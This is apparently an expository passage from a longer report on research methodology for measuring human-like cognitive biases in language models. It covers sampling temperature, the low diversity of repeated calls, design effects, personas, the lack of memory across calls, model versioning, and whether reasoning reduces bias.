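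If the answer is a single token, the log-odds ratio can be corrected for temperature. For the first model it equals 0.8/T, so multiplying by T gives 0.8 at any temperature above 0. No such correction exists for a model that reasons before answering, because temperature also affects every token of the reasoning.

Lin warns against running different conditions at different temperatures. A model with a gap of 1.0 under both frames has no framing effect, but it would choose the guarantee 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at 0.5. Running one frame at each temperature would therefore show a false framing effect of 15 points.

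### The "correct answer" effect in GPT-3.5

A temperature of 1 does not guarantee varied answers. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, reran 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people. They used text-davinci-003, the late GPT-3 model often called GPT-3.5, with about 1,000 separate calls per study. The model is far older than those now in use, but the study remains the clearest example of the problem.

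In six of the 14 studies, the model answered a central question so uniformly that the planned analysis was impossible. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as if they had one right answer. Of the other eight studies, three reproduced the original result with the model, and four had done so with people in Many Labs 2.

One of the six was a framing study in which respondents decide whether to travel to a distant store to save the same amount on either a cheap item or an expensive one. In Many Labs 2, 49% of people said they would go for the cheap item and 32% for the expensive one. The model chose to go in all 520 runs of each condition.

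The frame may have affected the model even though the bias score is zero. If the answer works like a choice between two tokens, 520 identical answers show only that the logit gap was probably about 5 or more. A frame that reduced the gap from 9 to 6 would have changed the probability of each answer by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The model's nearly uniform answers about its politics depended on the order of the options, so they weren't a sign of firm opinions. It chose strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs when that option came last. When the order was reversed, putting strongly liberal last, it chose that in 99.3% of runs.

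Low variation also inflates standardized effect sizes. Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation, so a one-point difference on a rating scale gives a d of 0.8 if the standard deviation is 1.25, and 10 if it is 0.1. People tend to see an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat costs more. This effect had a d of 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in the model. Much of that gap may come from how little the model's answers varied, so a comparison in points on the original scale would be more informative.

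### Variation between people and variation between calls

When a group of people answers a question,

total variance = variance between people + variance within each person

The second part is how much a person's answer would change if they could answer again with no memory of the first time. Repeated calls with the same prompt produce variation comparable only to this second part. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), which compared how people and a model interpret words such as "only" and "even", describes the variation between calls as noise around a single judgment. At a temperature of 1, the model gave the highest possible rating in every trial with "only".

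A percentage means something different for a group of people than for repeated calls to one model. In the gains version of the disease problem, 72% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose the guaranteed outcome. Perhaps nearly all the participants had a clear preference, and 72% preferred safety. A model that chooses the guarantee in 72% of calls is giving both answers to identical text. A second, similar problem could reveal the difference. People who chose the guarantee the first time would probably tend to do so again, but a model's choice in one stateless call doesn't help predict its choice in the next.

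Another difference is that simulated participants share errors. The average of many people's guesses is often better than a typical guess because their mistakes partly cancel out. Lin notes that simulated participants have failed to reproduce this "wisdom of crowds" because they behave like one body of knowledge. If a city has 90 bridges and a model's estimates center on 55, the average of a thousand calls will be very close to 55.

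### A population made of one model

Some paradigms do not work at all if repeated samples stand in for a population. The false-consensus effect is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. In each run of the PsyAgentBench version, the model gave a preference and estimated the percentage of others who shared it. Bose compared the estimate with the share of runs that produced the same choice.

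The model's estimates of how many others would make the same choice were too low in every condition, by 3.8 to 18.5 points, which is the reverse of the human effect. This happened because samples from one model agree with each other much more than people do, while the model's estimates stayed close to the modest majorities common among people. Suppose 95% of runs choose option A and estimate that 80% of others would too. That estimate is 15 points too low for the runs, but 20 points too high for people if only 60% of them choose A.

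Bose treats the reversal as a measurement artifact and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population. The prompt would also have to specify who the "others" are, since the correct estimate for Americans differs from the correct estimate for other copies of the model.

The original false-consensus studies instead checked whether people who chose an option gave a higher estimate of its popularity than people who rejected it. This comparison doesn't need the true percentage, only respondents on both sides. One scenario that Park and colleagues reran asks whether the respondent would let a supermarket commercial use footage of them. The model refused in only three of 1,030 runs. A second scenario, about contesting a traffic ticket, produced enough disagreement for the comparison, and the model showed the effect (d = 1.27, against 0.95 for people in Many Labs 2).

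Even that match is hard to interpret. One explanation of the human effect is that people mostly know others like themselves. Two runs of a model share the same training and differ only in which tokens were sampled. If the choice came first in the text, the model may simply have derived the estimate from it.

### How many observations a study has

Stateless calls with the same prompt are a proper random sample of one thing, the model's answers to that prompt. Treating them as independent evidence about anything broader is pseudoreplication, meaning that repeated measurements of one unit count as separate units. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

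design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples per item and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between items. With 30 items, 10 samples each and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 300 answers carry about as much information as 300/8.2 ≈ 37 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats all 300 as independent would be almost three times too narrow.

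With 100 samples per item, the 3,000 answers would still be equivalent to only about 37 independent answers, and a single call per item would give 30.

The correction matters even when ρ is small. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The intraclass correlation ρ was only 0.171, but each prompt had about 25 responses, so the design effect was 5.15 and the effective sample size was about 1,716. The study notes that its published intervals are therefore roughly 2.3 times too narrow, although its main effects kept the same direction in an analysis that accounted for clustering. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate clustered standard errors directly from the scores.

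In a bias experiment, the correction should apply to the bias scores rather than the raw answers. If each of 30 quantities appears with both a high and a low anchor, the researcher can calculate one difference per quantity and analyze the 30 differences. Because each quantity is compared with itself, it no longer matters that some are much larger than others. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends this kind of paired analysis when the same items appear in several conditions.

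Which unit a study needs many of depends on the conclusion it wants to draw:

| Unit with many independent examples | What the result can generalize to |
|---|---|
| calls with one prompt | this model's answers to this prompt, at these settings |
| items | similar items given to this model |
| wordings | other suitable wordings of the test |
| models | other models of the same kind |
| people | the human population they come from |

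Models are usually what a study has fewest of. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models only, and suggests using at least 20 when fitting a statistical model of how much language models vary. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that panels of 11 to 20 models can produce false positives in 8% to 12% of tests when the rate should be 5%. The LifeEval comparison of reasoning and chat models involved thousands of answers but only eleven models, several from the same developers, so even the large gap in their hard-easy coefficients is only suggestive.

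### Raising the temperature

*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) followed up on GPT-3.5's uniform answers and found that temperature was one of the main causes of low variation. Raising it sometimes helps. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reran an experiment on how much stock people order when demand is uncertain. Qwen-32B's answers clustered on a few quantities, and a higher temperature spread them out and brought them closer to the human distribution. However, the researchers allowed up to three attempts per answer and compared only the successful ones, which may have removed some of the nonsensical answers that high temperatures produce.

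Other results are less encouraging. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), three chatbots gave more varied survey answers at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0, but in every condition their answers varied much less than people's. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) asked models for word associations. No model matched the variety of 100 people's answers at any temperature, and the answers of the largest, a Qwen model, hardly varied even at 2. As the temperature rose, the models' answers also became less typical of what people say.

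The formula helps explain both findings. With a logit gap of 5, the favored option has a probability of 99.3% at temperature 1 and still 92% at temperature 2. A higher temperature also gives more probability to every unlikely token, including those no person would choose.

A researcher could choose the temperature at which the spread of a model's answers best matches that of human answers. This may be useful for simulation, but the match wouldn't be evidence that the model resembles people, because the researcher chose the temperature to produce it.

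### Adding personas

The other common remedy is to begin each prompt with a persona, a description of a person for the model to answer as. Using many different personas might supply the missing variation between people. Park and colleagues tried this with a dilemma about pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five others. They gave GPT-3.5 random combinations of characteristics such as age, race, religion and education. GPT-3.5 answered that the act was impermissible in all 982 runs, while 83% of people in Many Labs 2 gave that answer.

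Newer models respond to personas much more, perhaps too much. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from the age, country, values and other attributes of one European Social Survey respondent. Given these personas, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions that the respondents had also answered.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
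|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of answers (people = 1) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Variance explained by the persona's attributes, in the same units | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Effective number of independent patterns across the 15 answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

With personas, Gemini's answers varied almost as much as people's, but for a different reason. The personas' attributes explained about a fifth of the variance in people's answers and 2.4 to 3.2 times as much in the models' answers. People with the same profile disagree with each other, whereas the models mostly gave the answer the profile suggested. The models' answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the person each persona was based on. A simple statistical model fitted to the human answers reached a correlation of 0.44 using the same attributes.

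Repeating the calls did not restore the missing disagreement. Suchecki and Florès ran GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas, at its fixed temperature of 1. Variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that the attributes left unexplained. The average intraclass correlation was 0.825, close to the 0.8 in the worked example. The 3,000 answers to a typical question therefore carried about as much information as 1,130 independent answers. The questions were about attitudes, and the figures might differ for errors of judgment.

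Studies with other tasks point the same way:

- *Personas Are Not People* (2026) scored three posts by each of 1,667 people, written in different Reddit communities. Real people's scores varied mostly from one post to the next, whereas with fixed personas almost all the variation was between personas.
- In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), players sometimes had to avoid giving the same answer as others. Personas based on 50 real participants moved the models' behavior closer to people's, but the models were still significantly worse at diverging.
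- *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that personas worked best for questions on which people differ little and for respondents with common answers. Those are the cases with the least variation to restore.

Personas can also overwhelm the manipulation in bias experiments. In a PsyAgentBench test of reciprocity, another player asked the model for a burdensome favor, in some cases after doing the model a favor first. With an agreeable persona the model always complied, and with a skeptical one it almost never did, whether or not it had received a favor.

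A persona can reverse an effect. With the named disease problem, the skeptical persona changed gpt-oss-120B's framing effect from 0.619 to −0.319. A simulated sample in which half the prompts had this persona and half had none would have an average effect of 0.15, and other mixes could give any value between the two original effects. In a human study, the mix of personalities comes from the population the researcher samples, but in a simulated sample the researcher would choose the mix and therefore the result.

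### Settings that researchers cannot choose

Many current services no longer let users set the temperature. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request changes it from the default. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Claude Sonnet 5 has dropped the setting too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values, but Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that text generated at those values may lack its usual watermark. An experiment that compares temperatures on that model could therefore also be comparing text with and without a watermark.

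If a temperature setting is ignored without an error message, the researcher may not notice. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that it ignores the temperature for Sonnet 5. The developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite also ignore it, and that Google plans to make later models return an error. A researcher who ran such a model at settings of 0 and 1 would get much the same results and might conclude that the bias was robust to temperature. For Gemini 3, Google's *gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends staying at 1.0, because lower values can make the model repeat itself or perform worse.

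Some details about OpenAI's models come from users on the company's developer forum. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one user reports that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano accept only a temperature of 1. *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists GPT-5.2 as accepting other values when its reasoning is off. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* includes an error message stating that token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models.

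When a service fixes the temperature and hides the probabilities, repeated calls are the only way to estimate the distribution. A hundred calls give a 95% interval of about ±10 points for an option that the model chooses half the time. If an option never appears in 160 calls, its probability could still be as high as 2.3%. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can read the logits of a single-token answer and calculate the bias score at any temperature.

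### Reporting whole distributions

The anchoring index of 0.25 in the bridge example could arise because every estimate moved moderately towards the anchor, or because the model copied the anchor in a quarter of its calls and otherwise answered about 57. Both patterns would produce the same mean estimates. They call for different explanations, and a histogram would distinguish them.

Studies should therefore publish all answers for each item and condition, or at least the share of each option and the spread of numerical estimates. Lin also recommends archiving the raw outputs and reporting the settings, the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation. Researchers should also report whether the service applied the temperature they requested.

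Refusals and unreadable answers belong in the distribution too. In a PsyAgentBench test of favoritism towards one's own group, gpt-oss-120B refused to take part in 23.8% of runs with no persona and 1.9% with a skeptical persona, so comparing the averages of the remaining answers means comparing samples that were filtered differently. Bose nearly missed this because the scoring program had counted the refusals as unreadable when they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones.

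The human data need the same treatment. If a quarter of people repeat the anchor and the rest ignore it, a model whose estimates all shift slightly toward the anchor does not reproduce their behavior, even if its anchoring index is identical. Testing each person on many quantities would also show whether the same people copy the anchor each time. Repeated calls to a single prompt cannot show this kind of consistency in a model, however many are made.

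## What changes when the participant has no lasting memory

Asking one person many questions can reveal a stable habit, because the same person gives every answer and remembers at least some of the earlier ones. A language model can answer a thousand questions from the same weights without any record of its other answers. Some paradigms work just as well without that record, but in others its absence changes what the score means.

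### Weights, context and saved notes

People use "memory" for three different things in a language model. The first is the knowledge that training stores in the weights, which stay the same while people use the model. The second is the context, the text the model receives with a request. In a chat, the program resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the model can refer back to it. The third is a feature of some chat products, which save notes about a user or search old conversations and add what they find to later prompts.

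Saved notes can spoil an experiment without the researcher noticing. If someone runs the low-anchor condition in a chat app and later runs the high-anchor condition from the same account, a note from the first session could reach the model in the second. Stateless calls avoid this.

### The same person in both conditions

In a within-person design, each participant takes part in every condition. This gives more precise results because people differ a lot from each other. Suppose estimates have a standard deviation of 20, and two answers from the same person correlate at 0.6. The difference between the two answers then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 20² × 0.4), or about 18, compared with about 28 for answers from two unrelated people.

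Human participants remember earlier trials, which can cause carry-over effects. They get better with practice, learn from feedback, guess what the study is about, or stick to an earlier answer to seem consistent. Researchers therefore vary the order of conditions, or leave weeks between sessions so that people forget.

Stateless calls remove carry-over completely, but no participant is shared between conditions, so pairing run 1 of one condition with run 1 of another has no statistical benefit. A model can use feedback that appears in its context, but that feedback is not carried over to the next call.

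Asking all the questions in one conversation brings back carry-over in a different form. Lin points out that the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, which pushes it towards answers consistent with them. If a superficial feature of the prompt produced the first answer, agreement among the later ones comes from the text and is not evidence of a construct.

In an invented example, a model answers ten questions about risky choices in each of 100 conversations. In each conversation, its first answer is equally likely to be cautious or bold, and the other nine match it. About half of the conversations are therefore cautious throughout and the rest are bold, so the ten items correlate perfectly, misleadingly suggesting that the researcher tested two types of people. If each question were asked in a separate conversation, the same model would answer each one cautiously half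 the time, and its answers would be uncorrelated.

Lin notes that in long conversations, recent text can come to outweigh older text, so a model may contradict its earlier answer to the same item. Repetition also does not reliably improve performance the way practice can. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* reports that telling Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to "Think again" over nine turns lowered its accuracy by about 10%.

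Researchers can test where a model's consistency comes from by editing its earlier answers. If they change "cautious" to "bold" in the transcript, a model with a stable disposition should move back towards caution in its next answer. If its next answer is also bold, it is following the text. The edit is worth trying on people too, because in Petter Johansson and Lars Hall's choice-blindness experiments, many participants who received the photograph they had rejected explained why they had chosen it.

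### Hindsight without a forecast

After learning how something turned out, people tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Psychologists have studied this hindsight bias with two designs since 1975. In the memory design, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When the students believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. In the hypothetical design, participants who never made a forecast learn the outcome and say what they would have predicted without knowing it.

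The memory design doesn't work on a stateless model, because the model has no earlier forecast to misremember. If the researcher pastes the forecast into the prompt, the model can copy it. A product that saves notes might be a closer parallel. If it condensed an old conversation into a note after the outcome was known, the note could misstate the forecast, and researchers could measure the distortion.

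Jhang's November 2026 study used a version of the hypothetical design with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In separate calls, the models rated the probability of an outcome under four conditions:

- as a forecast, with no outcome given
- looking back, after the prompt disclosed that outcome and told the model to set it aside
- looking back, without the instruction to set it aside
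- with the forecast question repeated after the prompt disclosed the outcome

Each outcome served as the disclosed one in its own set of calls. The bias score is the rise from the forecast to the later rating, averaged over both outcomes. If the forecasts are 70% and 20%, and the ratings after disclosure are 76% and 24%, the score is (6 + 4)/2 = 5 points. These are the results when the models gave a single estimate:

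| Model | Shift, told to set outcome aside (points) | Shift, not told (points) | Probability when asked the forecast question after disclosure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | −1.9 | +9.0 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −4.0 | −3.1 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 | 92.8 |
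| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | −7.8 | +46.4 | 94.0 |

With the instruction, no model showed the human effect. Jhang planned to test only for positive shifts, so the negative shifts are descriptive. Jhang suggests that the backward-looking wording, noise in the forecasts or exposure to the public test items may have contributed. Overcorrection is another possible cause. To rule out the wording as a cause, a researcher could have the model rate one outcome after disclosing the other, so that only the disclosed outcome differs.

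Without the instruction, three models shifted by more than 45 points. It would be a mistake to call this an enormous hindsight bias.

When Jhang repeated the forecast question, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 100% to every disclosed outcome. It evidently took the question to cover everything in the prompt, and it probably read the backward-looking question the same way. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini with high effort gave disclosed outcomes only about 75%, which suggests they were still treating the question as a forecast. The differences between models in the middle column may therefore come mostly from how each model interpreted the question.

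The effect of the instruction also depended on the answer format. When gpt-oss-120b gave five weighted estimates instead of one, the instruction's effect rose from 0.0 to +6.2 points (95% interval 3.6 to 8.8), in the same direction as in humans.

### Conjunctions asked separately or together

In problems like the Linda problem, whether a respondent can notice the logical constraint depends on seeing the statements together. Jhang wrote 20 new character sketches, each with a fitting statement A and a less likely statement B. The models rated A, B, "B and A" and "B or A (or both)", either in four separate calls or in a single call. The score is the probability of the conjunction minus the probability of B, so a positive score is an error. These are the averages for single estimates:

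| Model | Asked separately (points) | Asked together (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | +13.0 | −2.8 |

Every model scored lower when it rated the statements together. For the first four, the drop was 2 to 3 points, and Jhang confirmed it in preregistered tests. The drop was much larger for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3, although these results are only descriptive. Both models made the conjunction error on average when rating the statements separately, but not when rating them together.

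The error is more persistent in people. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 students a version of the Linda problem with two options, and 85% chose the conjunction. The students could see both statements at once, so the closest match is the joint prompt, where no model made the error on average. The match is still loose, since the students picked an option while the models gave four probabilities. The separate calls are more like giving each statement to a different group of people.

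Separate calls also make it risky to count errors instead of averaging the scores. Suppose a model's typical rating for the conjunction is 1 point below its rating for B, and each rating varies randomly between calls with a standard deviation of 2 points. The conjunction will be rated higher than B about 36% of the time, even though the model has no tendency towards the error.

Jhang cautions that the joint prompt changes two things by making the logical constraint visible and putting the answers in one text. A conversation that revealed one statement at a time could help separate these changes. Suppose a model rates B at 2% in a separate call, but in the conversation it rates the conjunction at 12% and then B at 15%. The two answers in the conversation are coherent, but only because the model raised its rating of B to fit its earlier answer.

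### Confidence over five turns

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's stated confidence changes as it builds on its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each answered 15 questions. In one condition, four follow-up prompts such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" continued the conversation. In another, the model got the original question five times in fresh contexts.

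Harshavardhan predicted that confidence would rise during the conversation, but Claude's fell by 3.2 points between the first and fifth turns, compared with 0.4 points across fresh contexts. Nearly all of the fall came from the five open-ended questions, where confidence dropped from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 2.6 points on those questions, but its overall change was not statistically significant. Gemini's confidence hardly changed. On factual questions, all three models started near 100% and stayed there.

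Even the result for Claude is weak evidence that a model's own answers alter its confidence. One follow-up prompt asked what the model was most and least confident about, which invites it to mention doubts. According to the paper, this prompt also supplied the confidence figures and appeared only once per question, so it is unclear how the researchers measured confidence at both the first and fifth turns.

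The study's other main finding is that conversation prevents a "natural calibration improvement". Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first and second fresh contexts, but was 0.333 at the end of the conversation. Nothing carries over between fresh contexts, so the model cannot have improved by repetition. Scoring is a likelier cause, because five of the 15 questions were open-ended, with no single correct answer. If Gemini was certain every time, the error would be 5/15, or 0.333, when only those five answers were marked wrong, and close to 0 when they were marked right.

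### An earlier verdict in the prompt

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) varied whether the model had already given an answer. They gave GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version) six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty, on a scale from 1 to 10. The incriminating evidence came either before or after the exonerating evidence. In half of the conditions, the model also gave a rating after the first part of the evidence, and that rating stayed in the context when it gave its final one. Each model completed 720 independent trials.

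The human data came from an earlier study of 120 judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and laypeople. They made 715 final judgments, or about six each, so they could compare a defendant with the previous ones, whereas the models saw every case afresh. These are the mean final ratings:

| Respondent | Incriminating evidence first, one rating | Incriminating evidence first, two ratings | Incriminating evidence last, one rating | Incriminating evidence last, two ratings |
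|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |

People and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, although the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. Bessis and colleagues treat this as a bias, since the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order. They suggest that models may have learned it from ordinary writing, where later statements often update earlier ones. Three alternative system prompts, such as one that cast the model as a legal expert, did not remove the effect. One that told the model to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect in GPT-5.2.

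In people, the extra rating strengthened the influence of the last evidence they saw, lowering final ratings when that evidence was exonerating and raising them when it was incriminating. In GPT-4o, the extra rating raised the final rating in both orders.

Bessis and colleagues mention that GPT-4o may have anchored on its own earlier output, but simple anchoring fits only one of the two evidence orders. A rating made after only the incriminating evidence should be high and pull the final rating up, as happened. When the exonerating evidence came first, the early rating should have been low and pulled the final one down, but the final rating rose by 1.27 points, the largest increase in the study.

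Bessis and colleagues propose replacing the intermediate rating with a neutral question, to see whether answering twice is enough to produce the effect. Researchers could also change the first rating in the transcript from 3 to 8. If the final rating followed the new number, the written answer would be responsible. Another test would delete the first rating but keep the break between the two parts of the evidence. The break alone would explain the effect if the final rating stayed the same.

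### When the model changes between tests

Psychologists test people twice to find out whether a score is stable. Lin's example is a personality questionnaire whose scores correlate at 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks. The correlation is informative because the same people answered both times and lived through the eight weeks in between.

A commercial model may change between the first test and the second while keeping the same name. Lin warns that GPT-4 in March could differ substantially from GPT-4 in September. If a researcher measures anchoring in March, adds a debiasing instruction and measures it again in September, an update to the model could account for the whole change in anchoring or cancel out a real effect of the instruction.

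Such changes can be hard to track. In Jhang's study, the program that sent questions to GPT-6.1 Sol updated itself just before the main experiment, and only an automatic version check stopped the run. The next day, the model's published settings switched back and forth within minutes between two versions, which differed in parts of their built-in instructions and in maximum context length (500,000 or 272,000 tokens). Jhang did not test whether the switching affected the answers, and could not tell which version had handled any particular call.

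The model can even change partway through a conversation, because some services switch between models to save money or cope with failures. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues had one model write the early turns and another write the last, and found effects even when the second model wrote only one turn. If this happened in a within-person study, the later answers would come from a different participant working from the first one's transcript.

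Researchers can reduce these problems by requesting a dated version of the model, as Bessis and colleagues did, and by mixing the conditions in random order instead of running one condition after another. An update then affects all conditions about equally. Repeating a fixed set of questions throughout the study would help researchers notice when something has changed.

Keeping a copy of an open-weight model rules out updates, but a retest then measures little except sampling noise. Jhang's immediate repeats suggest how large that noise is. When each model answered 96 of the single-estimate hindsight questions a second time, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same number for 70, Sonnet 5.5 for 45 and gpt-oss-120b for 36. Waiting eight weeks before retesting a frozen model would add nothing. A score that stayed the same after unrelated conversations of different lengths would be better evidence of stability,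 because the context would have changed.

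## Evidence about the process behind the answer

In the invented bridge experiment, the mean estimate was 48 after an anchor of 20 and 73 after an anchor of 120. A respondent who starts at the anchor and moves three quarters of the way towards 57 would give those answers. A respondent who takes a weighted average of the anchor and 57, with a weight of 0.25 on the anchor, would give the same answers. The two rules give the same result for every anchor, so collecting more estimates could not distinguish them.

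To learn about the process, researchers need to observe or change something other than the anchor and the answer. With language models, they have varied how much a model reasons, compared models at different stages of training, and changed the activity inside the network.

### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

In psychology's dual-process theories, fast, associative thinking produces biases such as anchoring and framing, and slow, deliberate thinking can override them. People often compare the reasoning a model writes out before answering to deliberate thought. If the comparison is right, a model should become less biased as it reasons more.

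In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Obada Kraishan tested this prediction on 30 vignettes about business decisions, five for each of six biases. Each vignette had a control version and a manipulated version, and models answered on a 7-point or 11-point scale. The seven models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its thinking mode, GPT-5.1 (tested with reasoning on and off), DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Kraishan requested reasoning ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and ran every version ten times at temperature 1, for 12,350 calls.

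The services treated these ceilings very differently, as the average number of reasoning tokens per call shows:

| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its reasoning ceilings and used far less than the larger ones allowed. For GPT-5.1, the service converted each ceiling into an effort setting, and three different ceilings produced the same amount of reasoning. Reporting only the requested ceilings would have wrongly implied an eightfold range in how much GPT-5.1 reasoned. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 couldn't turn reasoning off, so Kraishan excluded their results at a ceiling of 0. Both models also often exceeded the ceiling of 1,024.

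Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used. The absolute size of the bias did not reliably fall in any model as reasoning increased. In all four families, reasoning models had slightly larger biases than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the average difference of 0.031 could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074).

This is evidence against a large benefit from a few hundred tokens of reasoning. Only Claude's reasoning varied in steps starting from zero. GPT-5.1 went from no reasoning to about a paragraph, and for the other two models, raising the ceiling from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens increased reasoning by less than 10%. The token count also covers only the separate reasoning phase, so a model that worked through the problem in its visible answer would count as not having reasoned. As in SynAnchors, the measure ignores the direction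 of the bias, so random variation counts as bias and a small reduction is harder to detect.

### Opposite results from the same benchmark

Kraishan's results for individual biases were more surprising. A score of +0.16 means the manipulation moved the average answer by 16% of the scale, in the same direction as it moves people's answers.

| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | Models in the human direction |
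|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | 7 of 7 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0 of 7 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0 of 7 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | 0 of 7 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | 1 of 7 |

Each row averages 85 combinations of model, ceiling and item, but these combinations all use the same five items. Kraishan therefore tested the five item averages, and only anchoring and framing differed reliably from zero after correction for multiple tests. Five items are too few to establish a reversal of loss aversion, even though the results for all seven models were in that direction.

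The vignettes came from a benchmark with quite different results. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) wrote templates for 30 biases and had GPT-4o fill them in for 200 management scenarios, with five versions per scenario, for a total of 30,000 tests. They gave the tests to 20 models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and found average scores of +0.41 for framing, +0.39 for anchoring and +0.33 for loss aversion.

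The sizes of the scores are not directly comparable. On an 11-point scale, a move from option 2 to option 4 scores 0.2 by Kraishan's formula, which divides by the length of the scale, and 0.5 by the benchmark's most common formula, which divides by the larger answer. But the signs should agree. Kraishan suggests three possible reasons why they don't: Kraishan's study tested newer models, it used only five items per bias, and it averaged ten answers at temperature 1 for each score, while the benchmark used single answers at temperature 0.

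A fourth possible reason is a difference between the two studies' formulas. Each test in the benchmark has a direction parameter, k, equal to +1 or −1. Malberg and colleagues multiply k by the control answer minus the treatment answer, whereas Kraishan subtracts in the opposite order. In the framing tests, the control version describes something positively and the treatment version describes it negatively, and people rate the positive version higher. If Kraishan's program used the benchmark's k unchanged, the same human-like answers would score positive in one study and negative in the other. The sign need not have flipped for anchoring, because the benchmark's full formula can measure each answer's distance from a reference value, such as the anchor. Kraishan writes that positive scores always mean the human direction, so the program may have allowed for the reversed order. Anyone could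 check in the published data whether ratings were lower under the negative description.

The labels can also mislead. In the benchmark's framing tests, the model rates something described by, say, a 90% success rate or a 10% failure rate, and there is no gamble. But Kraishan compares the result with the way people's choices between safe and risky options change with the frame, as in the disease problem.

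Kraishan also suggests that a model that maximizes average winnings would produce the loss aversion result, but this depends on the stakes. In the benchmark, the model chooses between a certain gain and a gamble with equal chances of losing that amount or winning more than twice as much. If the certain gain is $100, a gamble that wins $250 or loses $100 is worth only $75 on average, so a model that maximizes average winnings would take the certain gain. The gamble is worth more on average only if the possible win is over $300.

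### What the reasoning contains

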